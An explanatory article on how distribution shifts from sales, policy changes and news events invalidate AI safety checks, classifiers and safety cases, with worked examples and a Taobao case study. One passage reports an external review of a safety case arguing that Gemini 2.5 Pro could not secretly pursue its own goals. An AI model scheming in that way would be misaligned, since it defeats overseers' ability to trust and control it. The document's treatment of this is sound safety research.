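# Keeping AI safety checks valid when promotions, rule changes and news events suddenly change the data

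## Safety checks, test data and distribution shift

A safety check is a test, classifier or audit that an organisation uses to keep a model's harmful errors below a stated level, before release or while the model runs. Its builders measure how well it works on a set of reference data, under the rules that apply at the time. Conditions can change later. For example, a shop opens a sale and five times as many people write to its chatbot, a social network rewrites its policy on medical claims, or an election fills the feed with subjects that hardly anyone mentioned the month before. Such a difference between the reference data and current use is called a distribution shift, and it can make a check much less effective even if nobody has changed the code.

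Promotions, rule changes and news events tend to cause abrupt shifts in the data that end within hours or days. Most teams need longer than that to collect fresh labels and retrain. But many of these events are scheduled, so teams often have time to prepare.

### Three kinds of check

A pre-release test runs the model on a fixed set of inputs and counts the bad outputs. A shop might test its website chatbot on a thousand requests for help using stolen cards and a thousand ordinary questions about delivery. It would launch only if the chatbot refused nearly all the stolen-card requests and answered nearly all the delivery questions. Companies that build language models publish such results. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1, an older model, responded harmlessly to 98.76% of requests that broke the company's usage policy and refused 0.08% of benign ones. The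 second figure is needed because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first. Developers also add tests as new concerns arise. For the later Claude Opus 5, Anthropic added a set of multi-turn conversations about election integrity.

A classifier with a threshold scores each item in live traffic, and the system acts on every item that scores above the threshold. Stripe's documentation page *Supported attributes*, for example, describes a risk score for card payments from 0 to 100, where 65 or above means elevated risk and 75 or above means the highest risk. Merchants can adjust these thresholds. By default, Stripe automatically blocks payments in the highest band, according to its page *Transaction risk prevention*. Language models have similar checks. Prompts to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 pass through classifiers for topics such as cybersecurity and biology, and *Behold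 Mythos!*, a news article on the model's release, reports that a flagged prompt is either refused or answered by a less capable model.

A monitor tracks a classifier's behaviour to help detect failures. A shop's fraud team, for example, might plot the share of payments that the classifier blocks each hour and page an engineer when the share strays far from its usual value. Monitoring is necessary because a failing classifier looks much like a working one. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, points out that a fall in accuracy from 95% to 80% produces no error signal until correct labels arrive, and a periodic review may find the problem only after days or weeks. The blocked share is a crude measure, though, because harmful items that the classifier misses look like ordinary traffic and leave the count of blocked items unchanged.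 Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, try to address this with a monitor that estimates the chance that each verdict is wrong.

### Counting errors

A classifier's false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful items it lets through. Moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other. Adyen's *How can I find the balance between conversion and fraud prevention?*, a help page from another payment company, describes this trade-off in fraud prevention, where catching more fraud means blocking more genuine customers.

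Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. At a precision of 32%, about two of every three flags that human reviewers open waste their time. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) work out how much labelled data an operator needs to certify a minimum precision for a gate that, for example, blocks comments or approves an AI agent's actions. The certificate assumes that the labelled sample comes from the same distribution as the traffic.

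A classifier that scores messages by their probability of harm is well calibrated if about 80% of the messages with a score of 0.8 turn out to be harmful, about 30% of those with a score of 0.3, and so on.

The false positive rate involves only harmless items and the false negative rate only harmful ones, so neither depends on how common harm is. Precision does. Write π for the share of all items that are harmful, FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate. Then

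precision = π(1 − FNR) / [π(1 − FNR) + (1 − π)FPR].

When π falls and both error rates stay put, precision falls too.

### Three ways for the data to shift

Let x be an input, such as the text of a message or the details of a payment, and y its correct label, harmful or harmless. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of every combination: how likely it is, for instance, that the next message mentions a refund and is harmful. There are two ways to split it:

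P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y).

P(x) is the mix of inputs, and P(y) is the share of each class. P(y | x) is the chance of each class for a given input, and P(x | y) is the mix of inputs within a given class.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the probability of each label given the input, P(y | x), stays the same. A sale on garden furniture brings a flood of orders for tables, but each order is as likely to be fraudulent as it was last week. On election night, half the messages on a platform name a candidate, but moderators would label each message as they would have the day before. Raschka (2024), in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, calls this typically the least problematic kind of shift because what the model learned still applies in principle, though he adds that a severe case can do a lot of damage. A classifier that judges garden table orders poorly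 can go unnoticed while those orders are rare, but a sale will make its errors more frequent.

In label shift, the distribution of labels, P(y), changes, but the distribution of inputs for each label, P(x | y), stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses medicine as its motivating example. Diseases cause symptoms, so the number of sick people can change while the symptoms of the disease do not. In retail, a sale can draw a crowd of ordinary buyers while card thieves carry on at their usual pace, so fraud makes up a smaller share of payments. On a social network, abusive users might post more of the same abuse during an angry week.

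Concept shift is a change in the correct label for the same input. If a shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14, a return request on day 20 that used to be valid now breaks the rules. The same happens when a platform bans a type of post that it used to allow. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a tax law amendment that changes which taxpayers count as compliant. Collecting more data from before the change doesn't help, because some of the old labels are now wrong.

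Sandoval and Topcu wrote a policy for chatbots with a clause that counted an assistant's agreement to help with a harmful request as a violation, even if the reply itself contained nothing harmful. Two of the three classifiers they tried had no training on that clause. On one dataset, those two caught violations of it about twelve percentage points less often than violations of the clauses their training covered.

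These shifts overlap more than their definitions suggest. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that P(y | x) can change under label shift, so defining concept shift as any change in P(y | x) would include many label shifts. To tell the two apart in practice, a team can show a knowledgeable moderator the same message under the old and new conditions. If the verdict differs, the concept has shifted. Label shift and covariate shift can also both hold at once when the input fully determines the label, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) mentions.

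The terminology is inconsistent. Many researchers use "concept drift" for any change in P(x, y). *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a review of more than 130 publications, uses it this way. Readers have to check which meaning a paper uses.

### One classifier, two days

For example, a marketplace might use a classifier that catches 95% of harmful messages between buyers and sellers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. On a normal day, users send a million messages, 10,000 of them harmful. On the day of a big sale, they send five million, but the number of harmful messages from scammers is still 10,000.

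| | Normal day | Sale day |
|---|---|---|
| All messages | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Harmful messages | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful messages flagged | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 19,800 | 99,800 |
| Total flags | 29,300 | 109,300 |
| Precision | 32% | 9% |
| Harmful messages missed | 500 | 500 |

On the sale day, there are nearly four times as many flags as before, and only 9% of them are correct. The classifier and its two error rates have not changed, so anyone who checked only those rates could miss the problem.

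The effect on safety depends on how flagged messages are handled. Suppose a review team can read 30,000 flagged messages a day, just enough for normal traffic. If the team reviews them in the order they arrive, on the sale day it will reach about 2,600 of the 9,500 harmful messages that the classifier caught. If the system blocks flagged messages automatically, it will stop all 9,500 but also block nearly 100,000 harmless messages. A higher threshold could bring precision back to 32%, but it would have to reduce the false positive rate to about 0.4%, and the classifier would probably then catch less than 95% of harmful messages.

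Calibration also gets worse. Under label shift, the odds of harm at any given score change in proportion to the overall odds, which here fall from 1 to 99 (harmful to harmless) to 1 to 499. A score of 0.5 that meant a 50% chance of harm on the normal day means about 17% on the sale day. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) describes the opposite change during an outbreak, when the disease causes the same symptoms as before but a person who has them is more likely to be ill.

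News can push the share of harm up or down. *Offline events and online hate* (Lupu, Sear and colleagues, 2023) followed 59 million posts in 1,150 online hate communities from June 2019 to December 2020. The number of hateful posts rose after the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020 and around the US elections that November. Their share of all posts rose after the killing but fell around the elections, when other posts grew faster. The election weeks are thus a real counterpart to the sale day, at least in direction. The researchers chose these communities because they contained hate speech, so the shares are a poor guide to an ordinary platform. They also counted hate with their own classifiers, which were between 91.7% and 98.3% accurate on test posts, and the comparison over time is valid only if the classifiers' errors stayed fairly steady.

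When the share of harmful messages rises, a classifier can appear to improve while missing more of them. If 50,000 of a million messages were harmful, the precision of the marketplace's classifier would rise to 71%, but the number of harmful messages it missed would rise from 500 to 2,500.

The sale-day example is also simpler than a real sale because it assumes that harmless messages look the same as usual. In practice, many more customers would write about late parcels and discount codes. If that raised the false positive rate from 2% to 3%, precision would drop to 6%.

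### Speed, notice and cause

The probabilities describe what has changed, but to decide what to do, a team also needs to know how fast the shift comes, how much notice there is, and whether a business decision, an outside event or an attacker caused it. Speed, notice and cause vary independently. *An overview of concept drift applications*, by Žliobaitė, Pechenizkiy and Gama, likewise lists the source of a change, its type and its predictability as separate properties.

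| Event | Speed | Notice | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-day sale | Hours | Date known, size uncertain | Business decision |
| New returns or content policy | Immediate once in force | Date and wording known inside the company | Business decision, sometimes forced by a new law |
| Election | Days | Date known, result and mood unknown | Outside event |
| Killing, disaster or sudden war | Hours | Usually none | Outside event |
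| New fraud technique | Hours to months | Known only to the attacker | Attacker |

Whether a change is fast depends on how long a team needs to react. Webb and colleagues call a drift abrupt when it finishes within some maximum duration, which they leave unspecified because it differs between fields. They contrast a market crash with a recession. They call a change that is over almost at once "blip drift" and give Cyber Monday as an example. Blips are a risk for systems that adapt automatically, because a model that adjusts to the sale and fails to switch back will be wrong the next day.

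People may know when a shift will happen without knowing how large it will be, or know both without knowing what users will write. The date of the 2020 US election was known years ahead, and Lupu and colleagues measured its effect against a baseline from a month earlier, in case communities reacted early. Hate speech about gender identity and sexual orientation more than doubled by Election Day, although those issues had not been prominent in the campaign. Unscheduled events can also shift the data in the same week as a scheduled one. Just before the vote, hate speech about religion surged, seemingly in response to events in Europe.

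Some research on concept drift excludes scheduled shifts by definition. Lu and colleagues describe drift as "unforeseeable", and *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) argues that a known seasonal pattern, like hotter weather every summer, is part of the concept and therefore not drift. That is reasonable for a model whose data cover many summers, but it does not help a shop whose test data come from March and whose sale is in November. An earlier overview, *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010), treats predictability as an assumption in the design of the learning system, separate from the change itself. This view seems more useful, because some people may expect a change that others do not. The marketing department has known about the sale for months, but the people who run the fraud classifier may only find out when the traffic changes.

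The cause of a data shift limits how a company can respond. A company can delay its own sale, open it to a tenth of its customers first, or cancel it, but it can only prepare for an election. Outside events matter to moderators. Rasmussen and Petersen (2023), in *The event-driven nature of online political hostility*, found that offline events drove all the major changes in political hostility on Twitter during the 2020 election year. Attackers respond to whatever the defender does, and they can choose to attack on the day of a sale.

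Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* that changes with different origins may be indistinguishable in the joint distribution P(x, y) and still call for different responses. Suppose the share of payments that a shop's classifier blocks drops by a third in one afternoon. A promotion may have brought in thousands of honest customers, and the classifier may be catching as much fraud as before. Or a fraud ring may have learned to keep its scores just below the blocking threshold. The blocked share alone cannot distinguish these cases, but checking the promotions calendar and reviewing by hand a few dozen payments that scored just under the threshold might.

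## What a passed safety test claims, and how the claim expires

Suppose the marketplace promises that at most one message in a thousand will be harmful and still reach a user. To test this, its team draws a random sample of messages, asks moderators to label them, and counts the harmful ones that got through. If the count is low enough, the check passes. In full, the team can then claim:

*For traffic from distribution P, under rules version v, with threshold t and model version m, the expected harm rate is at most e, with confidence 1 − δ.*

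The harm rate is the share of all messages that are harmful under the rules and reach a user. Here e is 0.1%, and a team that wants 95% confidence sets δ at 5%. The model version m includes the classifier and, for a chatbot, the language model behind it and its system prompt. P, v, t and m make up the scope of the check. The claim is H(P, v, t, m) ≤ e, where H is the expected harm rate.

The confidence level allows for luck in sampling. An unsafe system can pass if the sample happens to contain few of its errors, so the team needs a pass mark that such a system would rarely reach. If the true harm rate is at the 0.1% limit, the chance of finding no harmful message among n is 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 2,995. A clean sample of that size is enough to pass. But on a normal day the marketplace's true harm rate is 0.05%, half the limit, and even then the system would have only a 22% chance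 of producing a clean sample.

A larger sample helps, but the number of labels needed rises steeply as the true error rate approaches the limit. Priye and colleagues calculated how many labels a team needs to certify that errors stay below 10% in each of fifty groups, with an 80% chance of passing in each. The team needs 450 per group if the true error rate is 5%, and 13,407 if it is 9%. Even with that many labels, a 95% confidence level covers only sampling error, not the chance that next month's traffic will differ from P.

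### What each event changes

| Event | Part of the scope that changes |
|---|---|
| One-day sale | P, and t if staff move the threshold to cope with extra flags |
| New returns or content policy | v, and later P as users adapt |
| Election or disaster | P, and v if the platform brings in emergency rules |
| New fraud technique | P |
| Update by the model's supplier | m |

Provider updates are easy to miss. In *Unsolved Problems in MLOps*, an article on running machine-learning systems, Murphy and Underwood point out that GPT-4o at 16:18 may not be the same system as GPT-4o at 18:16, because the provider may have changed the model, the system prompt or the safety controls. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that such updates undermine the assumption that an owner can freeze a system once it has passed.

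The claim was only about the old conditions, so these events don't make it false. It expires in the sense that nobody can apply it to the new conditions without a further argument.

### How the claim stops being useful

Most simply, the error rates change. A sale brings in messages that the classifier judges badly, and more harm gets through.

The threshold can also stop giving the trade-off the team wanted. Suppose the marketplace considers a missed scam and a wrongly blocked message equally bad, so it blocks every message with a score of 0.5 or more. On the sale day, a message with a score of 0.5 has only a 17% chance of being harmful. To keep the same balance, the team would have to raise the threshold to about 0.83. Priye and colleagues measured a similar effect on CLINC, a dataset of requests to a virtual assistant. When 30% of requests were ones the assistant couldn't handle, precision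 under the old threshold fell to 75.3%, against a target of 90%. Reweighting the test data to the new mix raised precision to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests.

Calibration can fail even if a score still ranks cases well. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) compared several scores that a language model could use to decide when to abstain, and found that they ranked errors almost identically. But when the data shifted, the simplest score (the model's probability for its top answer) broke a 10% error limit three times as often as a learned uncertainty score did on one small model.

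A rule change makes some of the test labels wrong. If the new rules change the verdict on 1% of messages, the harm rate can rise by at most one percentage point, but that is ten times the marketplace's allowance of 0.1%. If the traffic has not changed, moderators can relabel the old sample under the new rules, which is quicker than collecting a new one.

Finally, there may be more flags than reviewers can read. A test that scores only the classifier's verdicts leaves this out.

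### Accuracy, robustness and unfamiliar inputs

Accuracy is measured on a test set, while validity is about whether that measurement applies to the conditions at hand. A classifier that misses 30% of scams can have a valid claim if its builders promised no better, and one that scored 99% in March may have no valid claim in November. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) use the term external validity for whether the evidence extends to the people, circumstances, time periods and workflows in which the system will be used. One of their examples is a hiring model that works well on past employees but has not been shown to work on all applicants, because nobody knows how the rejected ones would have performed. Similarly, a shop doesn't know how the payments it blocked would have turned out.

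A robust classifier makes only slightly more errors when its inputs change. Robustness helps a claim stay valid when P changes, but not when v changes. For example, a classifier that enforces a 30-day return period however customers word their requests is robust, but it will be wrong once the period changes to 14 days.

An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs that look different from the reference data. Some unfamiliar inputs are easy to classify, so an alarm doesn't necessarily mean that errors have increased. The lack of an alarm doesn't prove safety either, because detectors can miss some kinds of change. In the *SHIFT-JEV* experiments, every detector based on confidence or on the model's internal representation of the text missed changes in how common each class was. A simple statistical test on the predicted labels caught 95–99% of those cases.

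### Three hard cases

Suppose a tenth of messages are in Portuguese. During a news event, the classifier's error rate rises from 2% to 6% on those messages and falls from 2% to about 1.6% on the rest. The average is still 2%, so a claim about the average is still valid. If the team meant to protect Portuguese speakers, it tested the wrong claim and needs a separate one for them, which takes more labels. Priye and colleagues calculate that fifty groups need 450 labels each, while a single overall claim needs 179 in total.

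Now suppose that the error rates hold but the review queue overflows. On the sale day, the classifier still misses only 500 of the 10,000 harmful messages. But if flagged messages stay visible until someone removes them, and reviewers get to only about 2,600 of the 9,500 that the classifier caught, then about 7,400 harmful messages reach users. That is 0.15% of the five million, which is over the limit. The claim about harm is no longer valid, even though the claim about the classifier still is. To support the claim about harm, the team would have to add a maximum number of flags per day to its scope.

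In the last case, the check matches a policy that the company withdrew yesterday. Its test score has not changed but no longer applies. Sandoval and Topcu avoid this confusion by measuring adherence, the probability that a verdict agrees with the deployer's written policy. The deployer promises to keep adherence above a floor. Adherence can fall below that floor because the classifier learned a different policy or because the traffic has changed, and they treat these as separate failures. Under their definition, a score measured against the old policy does not count, but someone still has to label examples under the new policy to measure current adherence.

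### Does every event make a test stale?

The argument that tests go stale has three premises:

1. A test result depends on the data, rules, threshold and model version.
2. Events change at least one of these.
3. The change alters the quantity that the team tested.

The first premise is hard to dispute, and the second is true of all the events in the table. The third often fails. Suppose that traffic is a mix of several kinds, or regimes. Regime k has share w_k in the test data and w′_k today, and the model's error in it is r_k. If the error within each regime stays the same, the overall error changes by

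Σ (w′_k − w_k) r_k.

*Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) derives an exact decomposition of this kind. If the model is equally good in every regime, the sum is zero, however much the mix changes. If the model is better in some regimes than in others, the effect may still be small. For example, if messages about late parcels grow from 10% to 50% of traffic, and the error is 3% on them and 2% on the rest, the overall error rises from 2.1% to 2.5%, so a team with a limit of 3% doesn't need to do anything.

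The sale can also lower the harm rate. If the marketplace automatically blocks flagged messages, the rate falls from 0.05% to 0.01%, because the same 500 missed messages are now out of five million.

A measured drop in performance may not come entirely from a change in the world. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) followed systems in two underground mines for 34 months. It attributes the decline partly to the loss of some classes and to annotations with unclear boundaries, and gives an upper limit on how much of the decline could come from a real change in the signals.

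After an event takes a check outside its scope, the old result is no longer enough by itself. The team must either retest or show that the change is harmless, and statisticians have developed tests for showing this.

### Can a better test remove the need to retest?

A team that has measured the error in every regime can calculate the overall error for any mix of regimes in advance. If the error in the worst regime is within the limit, the team doesn't need to forecast the mix, because an average cannot exceed its largest member. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) estimates a model's error in a new setting before deployment. Its method corrects for a change in the inputs and for past decisions that determined which outcomes were recorded. On intensive-care records, it tracked the true error better than methods that correct for only one of these.

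Some safety claims hardly depend on the traffic a model receives. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer could argue that a model is incapable of causing a catastrophe. The developer trains the model on demonstrations of tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones. If the model still fails those tasks by a wide margin, users are unlikely to get dangerous help from it, whatever they type.

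These are good reasons to test widely and report each regime separately, but the team still needs to retest. A list of regimes includes only those someone thought of, and Ulichney and Coston's method assumes that the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same, when a rule change alters it. The true worst case is also useless as a guarantee for a classifier, because an attacker who sends only messages that the classifier misses produces a harm rate of 100% on that traffic. To get a useful number, the team has to exclude such traffic, which means making assumptions about P again.

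The incapability argument has a time limit too. Clymer and colleagues require the model to remain incapable throughout a "deployment window", even as it learns or as people modify it. They note that better software around a model has substantially increased what it can do, and they expect the argument to stop working for very capable models.

Retesting can be simpler than predicting the effect of a shift. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) covers a model that selects which possible equipment failures on an electricity grid need a full safety calculation. A threshold based on historical data loses its guarantee when the grid's operating conditions change. Correcting for the change would require knowing how the new conditions differ from the old ones, so the method recalibrates on a fresh sample from current conditions.

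### Safety cases after release

In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, companies set out the whole argument in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the conditions in which people will use it. It has objectives, arguments, evidence and a scope. A passed test like the marketplace's would be one piece of evidence.

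The scope can include an expiry condition. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a language model. The case allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and supporting software, and for some additional training. Once the model has used up this margin, the developer must prepare a new case. Clymer and colleagues would also require a reassessment to extend the deployment window, and would have auditors revoke a certificate if new evidence invalidated the case.

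Published safety cases do not always make clear when they expire. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The reviewers wanted the case to justify how long it would remain valid and explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it. They were concerned because some abilities the model was supposed to lack, such as awareness of its own situation, also make a product more useful, so the developer would be working to add them.

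In established safety engineering, Feakins, Habli and Morgan write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a safety case is a document that engineers maintain from early development until they retire the system. They reject the idea that testing can stop once a developer has made one compelling case. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) holds that the safety argument for an automated vehicle should always be valid after deployment. It calls for updates after events such as field incidents, new laws and breaches of safety indicators, which are measurements with set limits.

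An update doesn't always require rechecking every claim. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes linking each claim to its evidence and assumptions, so that engineers can see which claims a change affects and recheck only those. In the marketplace, a new rule on medical products would require rechecking the claims that depend on v, but not the measured speed of the review team. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a model's successful adaptation to new conditions is not evidence that it is still safe, so retraining does require a recheck.

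All of this depends on someone monitoring the system, but Murphy and Underwood cite a 2024 survey in which half of the practitioners who responded did not monitor their model's performance in production. Someone also needs the authority to act on the results. Mukundan and colleagues would require an institution to list in advance the changes that call for revalidation and to name who can suspend the system. They add that limits on use must appear in interfaces and staff procedures, because a limit that exists only in technical documentation may have little effect on what people do.

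## How a sales promotion changes data and model errors

The marketplace's sale day was an invented example. The most detailed published account of real sale days is about Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site, where a model estimates how likely each click on an advertised product is to end in a purchase. Although this model is not a safety check, it learns from past behaviour and gives each item a probability, as many fraud classifiers do. Sales promotions disrupt it badly, and its mistakes cost Alibaba and its advertisers money.

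Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Conversion Rate Fluctuation during Sales Promotions*, count 33 promotions on Taobao in 2022, which took up about half the year. They track the model with two measures. The first is AUC, short for "area under the curve". Pick at random one click that led to a purchase and one that did not: AUC is the probability that the model gives the first a higher score. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. The second is PCOC, the ratio of predicted to actual purchases:

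PCOC = Σ p̂ᵢ / Σ yᵢ,

where p̂ᵢ is the predicted probability for click i, and yᵢ is 1 if the customer bought and 0 otherwise. The ideal value is 1.

During the 6.18 sale, a big promotion held every June, AUC fell by as much as 10% and PCOC dropped to about one third, meaning the model predicted about one purchase for every three that took place. These are separate failures, since tripling every prediction would correct PCOC but not AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

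A single multiplier would not have been enough to correct the predictions, because the error varied by product category. On 31 October 2022, during the sales leading up to Double 11 (11 November), predicted purchases were 14% of actual purchases for women's clothing and 5% for sports shoes.

### Why fresh data did not help

In each of three sales that Chan and colleagues plotted, purchases per click fell in the days before the sale, presumably because shoppers were waiting for the discount, then surged, then recovered. Alibaba updates the model every day, so when a sale began, the model's newest training data came from days when purchases per click were low.

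Retraining faster is difficult because labels arrive late. Alibaba counts a click as a purchase if the customer buys within three days. A team that trains on yesterday's clicks will label some future buyers as non-buyers, but if it waits three days, the sale may be over. Other platforms have similar delays. *LDACP* (2024) reports that on the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, half the conversions from live-stream advertisements came within 50 minutes, but the slowest tenth took about three days or more.

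The usual solution is a delayed-feedback model, which uses the time customers normally take to buy to estimate how many purchases are still to come. These times change during a sale. Chan and colleagues tested three such models on a September sale day, and all three predicted less than half of the purchases. A version that discarded the last two days of data did better, but still predicted only 54%. *TWICE* (2026), a method for advertising, still assumes that delays stay stable within each group of clicks.

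### Finding a similar sale

Labels from past promotions are complete, so Chan and colleagues reuse them in a method called HDR ("historical data reuse"). HDR first describes each day as a list of numbers. Some are purchase rates from the previous three days, counting purchases made within one, two or three days of the click. Only the one-day rate is known for the most recent of those days, the one-day and two-day rates are known for the day before it, and all three are known for the earliest. The other numbers are the shares of advertisements shown for products that sell unusually well in promotions, such as cosmetics and toddler goods. These shares need no labels, so the team can also include them for the first ten hours of the day being described.

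The system then compares today's list with those of past days and keeps the two closest days. It measures closeness by cosine similarity, which is highest when two lists have the same proportions. For 6 September 2022, part of the "9.9" sale, it chose one day from the August sale and one from the June sale. Their purchase rates were 82% and 84% of the rate on 6 September. For an ordinary day in May, picked at random, the figure was 58%.

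### Working out the new class shares

The past sale still has too few buyers, so the next step gives its examples new weights. Write p for probabilities on the past day and q for probabilities today. The ideal weight for an example is

q(x, y) / p(x, y) = [q(x | y) / p(x | y)] × [q(y) / p(y)].

Label shift leaves the inputs within each class unchanged, so the first factor is 1 and the weight depends only on the class:

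w_j = q(y = j) / p(y = j).

The past shares p(y) are known. Today's shares q(y) are not, because the labels have not arrived, but the model's predictions ŷ have. For the same reason, the model makes each kind of prediction as often within each class as it did on the past day. Therefore

q(ŷ = i) = Σ_j p(ŷ = i | y = j) q(y = j) = Σ_j p(ŷ = i, y = j) w_j.

The numbers p(ŷ = i, y = j) form the confusion matrix C, a table of how often each prediction occurred with each true label on the past day. If μ is the list of today's prediction shares, the equation becomes μ = Cw, and its solution is w = C⁻¹μ.

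This estimator comes from Lipton and colleagues, who prove that it approaches the right answer as data accumulate, even if the predictor is biased or badly calibrated. The matrix must be invertible, which with two classes means that the model must flag harmful and harmless items at different rates. The predictions can be hard decisions. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) explains that they can also be random draws from the model's probabilities, which gives a "soft" confusion matrix.

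For a classifier that flags a share f of all items today, the equation reduces to

π = (f − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR).

On the marketplace's sale day, the classifier flagged 109,300 of five million messages, or 2.186%. Its false positive rate is 2% and its false negative rate is 5%, so the estimated share of harmful messages is (2.186% − 2%) / (1 − 0.02 − 0.05) = 0.2%. This estimate is correct and required no labeled messages from that day. The normal share is 1%, so harmful examples from a normal day would get a weight of 0.2 and harmless ones about 1.008.

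The estimate depends heavily on the label-shift assumption when harm is rare. Suppose questions about late parcels raise the false positive rate from 2% to 3%. The classifier would then flag 3.184% of messages, and the formula, still using 2%, would give a harmful share of about 1.3%. The team would conclude that harm had become slightly more common than usual, when its share had fallen by four fifths.

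At Alibaba, the assumption appears to hold between one sale and another, but not between a sale and an ordinary day. Chan and colleagues measured the share of clicks without a purchase that came from one group of users looking at one category of product. It was 1.10% in the September 2022 sale, 1.15% in a sale the following March, and 0.02% on an ordinary day. They report only four such combinations of users and products, but all four show a large gap between sales and the ordinary day. Reweighting data from an ordinary day to have as many buyers as a sale would therefore not make it a good substitute for sale data.

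The team has only ten hours of today's predictions, so it estimates the ratio of today's class shares to the past day's from those hours and also assumes that it holds for the whole day. In the example the team plots, the ratio stayed between 0.85 and 0.89 whichever hour it used as the cutoff. The system also penalises estimates far from the past day's shares, which keeps the weights from varying too much.

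### Fine-tuning a separate block

Simply retraining on the old sale does not work well, because this kind of model overfits when it sees the same data twice. Chan and colleagues add a small block of new parameters on top of the main model. For a click with features x, let p be the main model's probability of a purchase. The new prediction is

p′ = p + v(1 − p) − u p.

Here v is the chance that a customer who would not have bought on an ordinary day buys in the sale, and u is the chance that one who would have bought does not. The block estimates both from x, and the system limits any result to between 0 and 1. During fine-tuning, the new block's learning rate is a hundred times that of the main model's parameters. A separate copy of the main model continues its usual daily training, so the adjustment for the sale does not carry over into it.

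### What the method achieved

The offline test used the September sale day, and the training data started from 22 May. An average day in the dataset had about 40 million clicks and 600,000 purchases.

| Method | AUC | PCOC |
|---|---|---|
| Existing model | 0.793 | 0.471 |
| Existing model with a "promotion" input | 0.801 | 0.479 |
| Existing model without the last two days of data | 0.826 | 0.539 |
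| Direct retraining on past sale days | 0.779 | 0.718 |
| HDR | 0.875 | 0.990 |
| HDR without reweighting | 0.874 | 0.803 |
| HDR without the separate block | 0.771 | 0.861 |

Reweighting barely changed AUC but raised PCOC, the ratio of predicted to actual purchases, from 0.803 to 0.990. Without reweighting, the model predicted about 80% of the September purchases, which is consistent with the lower purchase rates on the two past days (82% and 84% of the September rate). Most of the improvement in ranking came from the separate block. Giving the existing model an input showing that a promotion was on hardly helped. The researchers think this may be because daily training erased what the model had learned from earlier promotions.

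That result covers a single day, but Alibaba also tested the method against its existing model on live traffic during the 2022 Double 11 sales. Purchases per click rose by 16% and revenue per thousand advertisements shown by 9%. Chan and colleagues write that HDR nearly resolved the drop in performance around promotion dates, but their figures for 31 October show a more modest improvement. PCOC in the five product categories listed rose from between 0.05 and 0.15 to about 0.7, so the new model still predicted over a quarter fewer purchases than occurred.

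Using same-day data also delayed the model update. The search for similar days finished at around 10:30 each morning, and the fine-tuned model went live at about 11:00. Until then, customers got predictions without that day's adjustment. Chan and colleagues accept the delay because most purchases come later in the day.

### Later work on promotions

These results are from 2022 and 2023, and later work suggests that both the problem and the benefit of HDR vary a lot between platforms. In *COTTI*, Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on data from Fliggy, Alibaba's travel site, during Double 11 in 2025. The existing model had a PCOC of 0.93, so it underestimated total purchases by only 7%. HDR left PCOC almost unchanged and raised AUC from 0.790 to 0.800. A simple promotion input, which had done very little at Taobao, brought PCOC to 1.05. It is hard to say why the results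 differ, because the two studies used different base models and products, and Huang and colleagues do not fully specify how they trained the rival methods.

Their own method, COTTI, reached an AUC of 0.813. One part of it, which needs no data from the day itself, raises predictions around the announced peak of the sale. The increase follows a bell curve in time and is larger where the model is less certain. Over ten days in December 2025, purchases per impression or click were 3.14% higher with COTTI than with HDR, though the researchers do not fully define this rate. They give no confidence interval, and the test ended two days before the Double 12 sale.

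COTTI also gives less weight to sale-time behaviour that differs from a customer's history. This improved the overall ranking but reduced the share of purchases in unfamiliar categories that appeared among the model's top suggestions by 0.08 percentage points. That loss is tiny for a travel site, but the same approach could be risky for a fraud team, which may need to catch unusual behaviour during a sale.

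Other papers change the model's inputs. *MOEF* (2021) addressed frequent promotions in a model that predicts clicks. *Cheaper is Better* (Tang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) adds each product's discount history to a purchase model for Taobao and corrects for differences between promotion periods.

### Fraud checks during sales

There is much less direct evidence on safety checks. *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (Lucas, Portier and colleagues, 2019) studied in-person card payments in Belgium from March to May 2015. For every pair of days, they trained a classifier to tell which day a payment came from, and used its performance to measure how much the two days differed. The 92 days fell into four groups that matched the calendar almost perfectly: working days, Saturdays with most Fridays, Sundays with public holidays, and weekdays in the school holidays.

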